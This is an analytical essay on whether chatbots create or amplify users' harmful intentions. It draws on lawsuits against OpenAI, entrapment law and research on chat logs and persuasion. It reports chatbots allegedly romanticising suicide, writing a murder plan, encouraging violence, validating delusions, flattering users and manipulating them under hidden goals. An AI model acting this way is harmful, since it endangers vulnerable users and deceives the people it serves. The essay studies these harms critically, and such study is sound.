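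The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' own summary of the eight suits that began the proceeding, with a warning that it is partisan. According to that summary, five families brought wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, and in the other three suits the users survived and are suing for themselves. Those three may turn out to be more informative, because a living plaintiff can testify about what he believed and wanted before he opened ChatGPT. He has an obvious reason to remember himself as perfectly well, but OpenAI's lawyers can cross-examine him about it.

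A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused harm but doesn't require them to prove that OpenAI was careless.

An earlier case against another company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, gave the families some encouragement. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the companion app Character.AI, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects the app's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted in the Daily Journal). She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, in a passage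 quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

If California's judges adopt that line, a family suing over a design defect would compare what happened with what would have happened if the user had talked to a better-designed chatbot, rather than to no chatbot at all. A jury could therefore find that a defect caused even an enabled harm like Karl's fire, so winning under this rule would not show that an AI created anyone's intent.

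The newest case has the clearest allegation of induced harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's account of the suit, he mentioned to ChatGPT that he was reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic philosopher. The family alleges that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted and later romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. Habib first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March.

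That order of events, if the full log confirms it, would be much better evidence of inducement than anything the Raines have alleged. It would still need support from outside the log, because a boy may have dark thoughts for months before he types one. Some of the evidence reported so far is weak. Mathias's father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the subject dominated the conversation, but not who kept bringing it up or whether talking about flourishing harmed him.

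### The company as a helper in crime

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University. The widow of one of them is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit. According to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow opposes the motion.

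Neither argument is about whether ChatGPT affected the gunman's intentions, so a court could accept both and dismiss the case without considering whether the chatbot had encouraged him. Even if the court rejected both, it would decide only that the suit can continue, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

A criminal case would be harder to bring. An accomplice generally has to intend that the crime happen, not just help someone who turns out to be a criminal. The classic American case on this point is *People v. Lauria* (1967). Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles and knew some of his customers were prostitutes. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring with them, but the California Court of Appeal held that his knowledge did not prove he meant to further their business.

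In *Lauria*, a California conspiracy case, the court said a jury may infer intent from knowledge when a supplier charges criminals inflated prices, sells something with no lawful use, or does far more business with criminals than lawful demand could explain. None of these fits a general-purpose chatbot that costs everyone the same. But the court left open the possibility that, for very serious crimes, knowingly supplying help is enough to infer intent. *Lauria* does not bind courts in Florida, where prosecutors would similarly have to show that an accomplice intended the crime.

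Under that second route, much depends on what the company knew. In the Florida case, OpenAI says it knew nothing. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada, victims and families also sued OpenAI and Altman, on grounds that include aiding and abetting. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the newer suits, by contrast, allege that the safety team recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities and that executives responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account of its decisions.

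If the allegation is true, people at OpenAI knew about the danger, which is more than a model processing alarming messages. That still wouldn't mean they wanted the shooting to happen. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists who used social media, the U.S. Supreme Court held that platforms do not aid and abet an attack merely by providing a general service to people they fail to remove. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot writes its own answers, whereas Twitter only carried other people's posts. That difference is real, but it concerns the help the company gave rather than its purpose.

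Intent is also irrelevant to an analysis of causes. If a chatbot talks Owen into arson, it plays the same causal role whether its maker was malicious, careless or blameless. The chatbot's own intent is a stranger problem, because it can write sentences that would show intent if a person had written them. No court appears to have treated a model or its maker as having the guilty mind that accomplice liability requires.

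### When urging is enough

Some crimes require less than intent. One is involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct, and in *Commonwealth v. Carter* it was applied to someone who had encouraged a suicide. Conrad Roy was an 18-year-old in Massachusetts with a history of suicide attempts. In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, pressed him in messages for days to carry out his plan to kill himself. During the attempt he had second thoughts and stopped, and she told him by phone to go on. He died. A judge convicted her without a jury, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

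Roy was plainly disposed to suicide before Carter's final instruction, so under a simple version of the subjective test, she did not create the intent. The trial judge looked at a much shorter period. He treated Roy as the cause of his own actions until he stopped, and found that Carter's instruction, followed by her failure to call for help, caused his death. Someone who has wanted to die for years can change his mind and then be persuaded to go through with it.

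This is a better way to read a long chat than judging it only by how the user began. A user might arrive with a plan, then waver in the third week and write that he may tell his sister. If the chatbot talks him out of telling her, the harm that follows is amplified in the sense used here, but the chatbot's contribution at that point could be decisive. The Raines allege something similar about the evidence that Adam wanted his family to find.

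*Carter* is hard to apply to the prosecution of a company. Carter knew Roy, knew what he was doing at that moment and spoke to him herself, whereas perhaps no employee of a chatbot company read the conversation. But a chat log would be stronger evidence than the court had of the crucial phone call. Nobody recorded the call, and the finding about what Carter said in it relied on a message she later sent to a friend.

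The Gates suit, from November 2026, alleges both encouragement and practical help. James Gates, of North Carolina, survived an alleged attempt on his life and is suing OpenAI and Altman on nine grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). He says ChatGPT acted as an "echo chamber" for his estranged wife as their marriage broke down, then wrote her a plan to kill him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has banned the user and is cooperating with police.

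The two halves of that claim need different evidence. A plan in the chat log would be almost enough to prove that ChatGPT helped. The echo chamber is harder to prove, because Gates would have to show what his wife believed about him before she described the marriage to ChatGPT. According to Law360's summary of the suit, her alleged delusions were that he was abusive and that he intended to leave her with nothing in a divorce. A person can reach the second conclusion without a chatbot, and fearing an unfavourable divorce is very different from intending to kill. If Gates proved only that ChatGPT helped with the plan, the case would be one of enabled harm, though still a very serious one.

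### When the police run the chatbot

Entrapment law applies directly if the police run the persona, but a charity ran the best-known early decoy of this kind. In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's rights organisation, created "Sweetie", a computer-animated girl who appeared to be a ten-year-old in the Philippines. Staff operated her in chat rooms for ten weeks and gave Interpol details of about 1,000 men who had offered money for webcam sexual abuse. The charity said its staff asked for nothing that the men had not offered first.

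Because a charity ran Sweetie, an American defendant would have struggled to plead entrapment unless the police had directed the operation. The charity later developed a version in which software could hold the conversations. Dutch police who used such a system would have to follow a 1979 Dutch Supreme Court rule that officers may not lead a suspect to acts other than those he already intended. This is close to the timing rule in *Jacobson*. The Netherlands changed its law in 2019 so that a suspect can be guilty of grooming even if the "child" is a virtual decoy.

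American police have begun buying more flexible tools. In 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported that Massive Blue was selling police an AI system called Overwatch, which operates fake personas on social media and by text message. Examples included a child, meant to catch traffickers, and a lonely, divorced protester, meant to approach activists. The reporters found no arrests resulting from its use.

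A decoy child persona that waits for an adult to make an offer gives him little more than an opportunity. A lonely woman persona that befriends an activist for weeks offers companionship, and the *Barraza* court named friendship and sympathy as examples of improper pressure. In Canada, the limits in *Mack* on whom police may approach would also apply to such a persona.

An undercover officer can befriend a handful of people, but a program could write to 50,000. If just one in 1,000 recipients was an otherwise law-abiding person who gave in, the police would have 50 new defendants, each of whom would look unusually willing to offend. A jury that saw only one of these cases would not know how many people had ignored the same messages.

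A police chatbot can keep every message from the first contact, its own instructions, and the replies of everyone who refused. This is one advantage over older stings like the one in Newburgh, where the recordings started too late. Defence lawyers should ask for all of these records. The refusals would fill one gap in ordinary sting records, but there would still be no comparison group.

### Selected excerpts and sealed logs

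Nobody outside the California litigation can check either side's account of Adam Raine's conversations. OpenAI says the family's original complaint used selective portions of the chats that need more context, and it has filed the transcripts under seal. Sealing them is reasonable, given what a suicidal teenager may have written about himself and other people. But OpenAI's own account is also selective. It includes the claim that ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, but readers can't tell when it did so or what it wrote next.

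The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Chail's case. Hilliard quoted the message in which Chail told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, but not her answer. According to press reports of the hearing, she called this "very wise". Someone who read only the judge's remarks would underestimate how warmly the chatbot responded.

The evidence of an earlier disposition is also weaker than it may look. OpenAI's public evidence that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT comes from what he told ChatGPT. He had no obvious reason to lie and may have been accurate. But depressed people can remember their past as darker than it was, and he was describing those years to a chatbot that, according to his family, was already affecting how he saw himself. Medical records or messages from before September 2024, or a friend's memory of that time, would be better evidence for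 either side.

The number of lawsuits does not measure how often chatbots cause harm. Lawyers choose cases partly for the strength of the chat logs, and families who never found a log are unlikely to sue. The increase from 12 coordinated cases to 33 partly reflects publicity and the time it takes to prepare a complaint.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided at trial whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide or violence. Conway and Seeborg ruled on whether cases could proceed, and Garcia's case ended in a settlement in early 2026. Hilliard came closest to a factual finding, after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, but he was sentencing Chail and did not have to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

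At a trial in San Francisco, jurors would see the full logs and hear both sides question experts about them. They would then have to decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in a death. They could all vote for the same verdict even if some believed that ChatGPT gave the user the idea and others believed that it strengthened an idea he already had.

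## What chat logs reveal about who influenced whom

Researchers can study long chat logs without waiting for a trial because some users have given them theirs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who, according to them or their families, suffered psychological harm while using a chatbot. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, some came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred others. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

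The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from only 19 people, and one person's chats make up almost a third of the text. When the files named the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which is much older than the models people use now. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can show how delusional conversations go but not how often they happen.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

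The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a wish to hurt someone or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 generally counted as a match, but codes about harm required a 9.

To check the labels, three researchers judged each item in a sample of 560. Their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.61, and Gemini's agreement with their majority view had a kappa of 0.57. Gemini missed very little, but the majority rejected 116 of its 299 matches. Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers also read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

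Even a full export needs some editing before analysis. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can rewrite a message or ask for a different answer. Moore and colleagues followed one branch and dropped hidden system messages, which can affect what the chatbot writes. That is reasonable for a broad survey, but an investigator would want the discarded branches. If Owen had asked for a new answer five times until one mentioned fire, he would look much more like someone steering the chatbot.

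### How the chatbots answered suicidal and violent thoughts

After each confirmed suicidal or violent message, the researchers looked for certain responses from the chatbot within the next three messages. A chatbot could give more than one of these responses, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
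|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives 17% as the share of violent messages that met with encouragement or help. This is almost certainly the figure for discouraging violence, used by mistake. The paper's introduction says a third, and its online summary gives 33.3% for encouraging or facilitating violence and 16.7% for discouraging it. Those percentages include a small statistical adjustment. Without it, about 28 of the 82 messages met with encouragement or help and 14 with discouragement, and 14 out of 82 is 17%.

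The 33.3% may still be much too high. The researchers checked every violent message from users but not every chatbot reply. In the validation sample, they agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten messages it had flagged as facilitating violence. If that error rate held for the 28 cases, only about eight would be real, or 10% of the 82. Ten messages are too few for a firm correction, and Gemini may be more accurate when the user has just mentioned violence. Only two of the 19 people sent more than four violent messages each, so the figure is also weak evidence about users in general.

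In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it "with her beside you". He had raised the killing himself, which points to amplified harm. But his grievance depended on believing his AI girlfriend had been alive, and in 18 of the 19 logs a chatbot claimed or implied it had feelings. If the chatbot gave him that belief, it supplied part of his motive before he mentioned violence.

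Gemini flagged 179 chatbot messages as facilitating violence. At most 84 of them can fall in the three-message stretches after those 28 user messages, so more than half came at other times. But if three in ten flags are correct, there are only about 54 real cases, and all of them could fit in those stretches. The flags therefore don't show that chatbots often proposed violence to people who had not just mentioned it, which would be alarming. The 179 messages are worth reading by hand, along with what came before them, because any cases of induced violence in these logs are probably among them.

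The researchers' summaries of the 19 logs give some idea of how people started. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another developed romantic feelings for a character while writing a screenplay. A third cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger. This resembles entrapment cases, where it matters a great deal whether persuasion overcame a person's reluctance. But here the persuasion concerned a belief, and none of these summaries describes what the person was like before using a chatbot.

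Counting how often one kind of message follows another is also a weak way to measure influence. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. But the baseline for that comparison includes conversations about unrelated subjects, such as physics, and users who never flirted with a chatbot. A better test would control for what the user and chatbot had already said.

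### A model with four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines who influenced whom in 390,447 messages from the same project. It uses the same labels for delusion, so it is not independent evidence. By those labels, users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The chatbots' higher rate does not show that they led users into delusion, since their messages may have been longer and had more room for a delusional claim.

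In the model, each delusional message adds to a hidden influence, which then fades. There are four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to his later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. On each path, the influence follows the same rule:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here *t* counts the receiver's messages, *z* is the hidden influence, and *u* is the number of new delusional messages that have arrived along that path since the receiver last wrote. The decay rate λ determines how fast the influence fades. Every conversation starts with *z* at zero.

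The model multiplies *z* by a strength, β, to get its effect on the next message. For a user, the prediction is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ × (influence from the chatbot) + β₂ × (influence from his own earlier messages)

The baseline α and the strengths differ from person to person. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding about 0.7 to them doubles the odds. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

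The strength of users' influence on chatbots is 5.68, against 1.25 for chatbots' influence on users, but comparing these figures alone is misleading because they leave out decay. A new message joins the total before the decay applies, so its influence has already faded once by the first reply. The last three columns below apply the formula to a single delusional message and show how much it adds to the log-odds of the receiver's next three messages.

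| Path | Strength β | Decay λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| User to himself | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The chatbot's influence on the user overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot between the second and third messages, but both are small by then. On the third message, the chatbot's influence raises the user's odds of a delusional message by about 10%, and the user's influence raises the chatbot's odds by about 6%.

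When a conversation has no earlier delusional messages, a typical user in this group has a 4.8% chance of endorsing a delusion in his next message. One delusional message from the chatbot raises that to 7.9%. One delusional message from the user has a larger effect on the chatbot, raising its chance of endorsing a delusion from 7.1% to about 21%.

### Did the chatbot only mirror the user?

Mehta and colleagues then removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. In this reduced version, the chatbot can still pick up delusions from the user, and the user's earlier messages can still affect his later ones, but the chatbot's messages have no effect on him. This matches an argument a chatbot's maker might well make in its defense, that the user brought the delusion and the AI only reflected it.

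The reduced model fitted much worse. The standard comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which takes twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts the data. The result was 2988.49 with three degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed with the path: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. If the path had no effect, a result above about 8 would occur one time in twenty.

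This is good evidence against the simplest version of the mirror defence, because the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user wrote next even after the model controlled for what the user had already written. The statistic is huge partly because the data include 180,921 user messages, so it does not mean the effect was huge. The rise from 4.8% to 7.9% is a better guide to the effect's size.

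### The chatbot's influence on itself

When delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, that influence can build up, so Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much had accumulated on each path at each point in the real conversations. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09 log-odds units, which roughly triples the odds of a delusion. Users' influence on themselves averaged 0.39, the chatbot's influence on users 0.38, and users' influence on the chatbot 0.24. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages had raised the odds that much for only 2.8% of user messages.

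A single delusional message from a user had a larger total effect on later replies (1.61) than one from a chatbot (0.92). The chatbots' average was higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.24 for users, probably because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages. The uncertainty ranges for the two averages also overlap.

A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones because it generates each reply from the conversation so far. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) traces something like this in journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Roose kept asking questions that assumed the chatbot had feelings, and its answers became more and more emotional. When he told it that he trusted and liked it, it declared its love for him. He tried to change the subject, without success, until he asked for help buying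 a rake and it went back to sounding like a search engine.

Roose helped start that exchange, but he did not want the part about love to continue. An undercover agent who kept returning to a subject the other person wanted to drop would be applying pressure, and a chatbot can produce the same pattern without intending anything.

But some of what the model counts as self-influence may come from the user. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. If the chatbot gave delusional replies throughout, the model would count each reply as a cause of the next, even though the pasted message could explain them all. The model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so it cannot distinguish a chatbot influenced by its own earlier replies from one still following its opening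 instructions.

### Why prediction is not enough

The economist Clive Granger proposed this way of looking for influence in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if it improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Mehta and colleagues say this falls short of ordinary causation. They argue that an experiment that deliberately drew people into long delusional episodes would be unethical, so the order of events is the next best evidence.

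Labelling errors could make a chatbot that only mirrors its user look influential. Suppose a user says something delusional, the chatbot echoes it, and the user repeats it. If Gemini misses the first message but flags the other two, the chatbot's delusion appears to come first and predict the user's. This is a realistic worry, since in the check Gemini missed about a fifth of the delusional user messages, and about a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional. Gemini was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's next message. The statistical model treats all the labels as correct.

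The user may also have held the belief before he stated it. Suppose he hints at it for an hour, the chatbot spells it out, and he agrees. The chatbot's message will predict his, even though he already held the belief. Similarly, a chatbot might be the first to mention fire in a conversation with Karl. Only evidence from outside the chat could show that the belief came first.

The model's baseline for each user comes from the same chats, so it describes how the person wrote while already using the chatbot. The timing rule in *Jacobson* requires evidence from before the first contact, so the baseline does not solve this problem. Interviews can fill part of the gap. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such episodes, and some of the 19 also gave interviews. But these people were describing the events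 after they had come to see the chatbot as the cause.

Slow influence is hard to see in this model because the hidden influence resets to zero whenever a new conversation starts. Half the conversations in these logs have 14 messages or fewer. Owen's three weeks of complaints might span twenty conversations, and the hidden influence would start from zero in each one, even if the chatbot remembered the previous evening's.

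The researchers also fitted their model to delusion rather than violence. They counted a belief as delusional if it was impossible or wildly implausible. The idea that a company humiliated Owen on purpose is neither, so the study might not have counted the flattery that led him to arson. Fitting the same model to violent intentions would be difficult, because the logs contain only 82 confirmed violent messages from users, compared with 27,677 labelled delusional.

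All of this evidence comes from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. Chatbots could have much less influence over most users, including many who hold strange beliefs. Replaying a log to another model would show what else a chatbot might have written, but not how the user would have answered.

### A large sample from ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues studied a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, rather than conversations chosen because someone came to harm. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

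Opus found severe potential for *reality distortion* in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these, Claude typically confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. This second figure also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the first does not show that most severe cases led to a false belief. The ratings are also rough. Opus came within one level of the human rating in more than 95% of checks, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

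In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude rarely invented claims outright. Far more often, it validated what the user already believed, the user built on that and sought more validation, and the distortion grew. The same thing happened in many of the 19 donated logs, so the pattern isn't due only to who donates logs. It looks more like amplification than induction, since the user usually supplied the first suspicion. But when a passing suspicion becomes a detailed conspiracy theory after fifty rounds of agreement, the chatbot may have supplied most of the content.

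This study has a serious gap for violence. The first screening step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that an AI should not empower someone to do harm. That would exclude Karl, as expected, but it could also exclude Owen, who arrived with only a grievance, if he told Claude on the last night that he was going to burn the warehouse. A developer looking for induced violence would have to keep these conversations and examine how they began.

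Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, which meant they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. They could detect an adopted belief or a regretted action only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their counts of actual distortion as probable lower bounds.

About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Distortion and signs that it had affected the user were both more common among vulnerable users. These users may have been easier to influence, or they may have brought more distorted beliefs with them. The study cannot separate these explanations, and a court weighing predisposition would have the same difficulty.

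Users' accounts of their own conversations are not much help. Most users who adopted a false belief went on believing it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which someone adopted a false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those in which someone acted on Claude's advice and regretted it received a lower share. A satisfied user may therefore have been misled by the chatbot without noticing.

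In rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues point out that different people may have started leaving ratings or that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. A developer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model at the same time.

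## Experiments that measure how far AI changes what people do

An experiment can supply a comparison that chat logs and sting records lack, by showing how people act when the other party behaves differently. Researchers recruit many people, randomly assign some of them to the encouraging chatbot, and count how many in each group act. Random assignment spreads dispositions roughly evenly, so each group gets a similar share of men like Karl and men like Owen. If one group then acts much more often, the chatbot is the likely reason.

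Random assignment comes close to the legal objective standard because chance, rather than a suspicious officer, determines who faces the pressure. But a random sample includes some people who were ready to misbehave anyway. Unless the researchers measured that readiness first, an average effect does not show whether the chatbot influenced those people or the others.

### Advice to lie for money

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. The pay ranged from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, although only a randomly chosen tenth of participants were paid. Most participants first read short advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. People wrote some of the advice, and the rest came from GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on the human advice.

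If everyone had told the truth, the average report would have been about 3.5. Reports from people who read no advice averaged 3.99, so some of them lied without being advised to.

| What participants read | Average report | Share claiming a six |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| AI advice to lie | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.59 | 38.9% |

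The AI's dishonest advice raised the average report by about 15%, while its honest advice had no detectable effect. Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice did not change the result, and their average report was 4.62.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a later experiment with 1,500 people, suggests that a different disclosure can help. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Leib and colleagues had disclosed who wrote the advice, which is less useful to a reader than knowing its purpose.

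The dishonest advice may have worked by giving people an excuse to over-report. Compared with people who had read honest advice, those who had read dishonest advice thought over-reporting was more common and somewhat more acceptable. But they gave these opinions after reporting their own roll, so some may have been justifying a lie they had just told.

### A stronger model with no clear effect

Three years later, a far more capable model had no detectable effect on a different decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with one of these advisers, and some with nobody. On average, they chose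 to give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The AI may still have had an effect, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in generosity. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a rough 95% range from £10 less to £1 more.

The most important difference from the die experiment is probably that the researchers did not fix the direction of the advice. Leib and colleagues kept only texts that clearly encouraged lying or clearly encouraged honesty. Maier and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to advise people about the donation and stay on topic, but not what to recommend. By the researchers' coding, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the human ones. When the model made the decision itself, it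 gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to people in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone tends to leave the average unchanged. Participants' first preferences also very strongly predicted their final decisions. Only people who were about to receive advice had to state a first preference, and stating it may have made them more reluctant to change their minds.

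The stakes differed too. Someone who wins £97 has more reason to think for themselves than someone who might gain a pound or two, though both payments depended on luck. Keeping lottery money also doesn't involve lying, so people may not have needed an adviser's permission to do it.

An average can also hide large changes in a few people. Two participants cut their planned donations by £96 and £73 after talking to the AI, and two others cut theirs by £97 and £56 after talking to a person. The chats may have caused these changes, or the participants may have reconsidered on their own.

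### When the AI sets out to persuade

AI has a much clearer effect when it is instructed to change someone's behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers had to work by text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

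English courts ask whether an undercover officer went further than an ordinary tempter would, and this experiment similarly compares AI with human persuaders. In the die experiment, AI advice had about the same effect as advice from ordinary people. By 2026, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, however, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

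Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, which are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to AI models that tried to get them to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting a signature.

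In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and behaviour mainly among people who did. The AI mostly got sympathisers to act, which looks more like amplifying a disposition than creating an intention. If the same held for harmful acts, the users most at risk would be those already inclined towards them, but this is a guess, since signing a petition is easy and respectable.

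The conversations in these experiments were short and openly about the cause. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

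This is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot can gradually steer its users in any direction. It is weaker evidence that Owen's chatbot did not steer him. The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the policy, which they may seldom have done, whereas Owen brought up his grievance every night. The covert chatbot also argued against what users already thought, while Owen's started by agreeing with him.

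### Flattery and manipulation

The trials closest to Owen's situation involve people who have fallen out with someone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in detail. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI.

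People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and one AI response to it. Those who read a sycophantic response were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The smaller effect is probably the better guide, because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

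This supports the first part of Owen's story, in which flattery makes an aggrieved man surer of himself. It does not support the last part, because arson is much more extreme than being less willing to apologise, and the participants reported only what they were willing to do. These two experiments also compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one and had no control group without AI, so the flattery may have made people less willing to reconcile, or the other AI may have made them more willing. The difference may not matter to a developer choosing between two models, but it matters when asking whether a user would have been better off without any chatbot.

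*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For one group, the model's prompt included instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For a second group, it included only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

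On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition. The manipulative version used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the other version. It was not significantly more persuasive, although it strengthened more people's existing beliefs in the investment studies. Results varied by country, and India differed from the other two in most comparisons.

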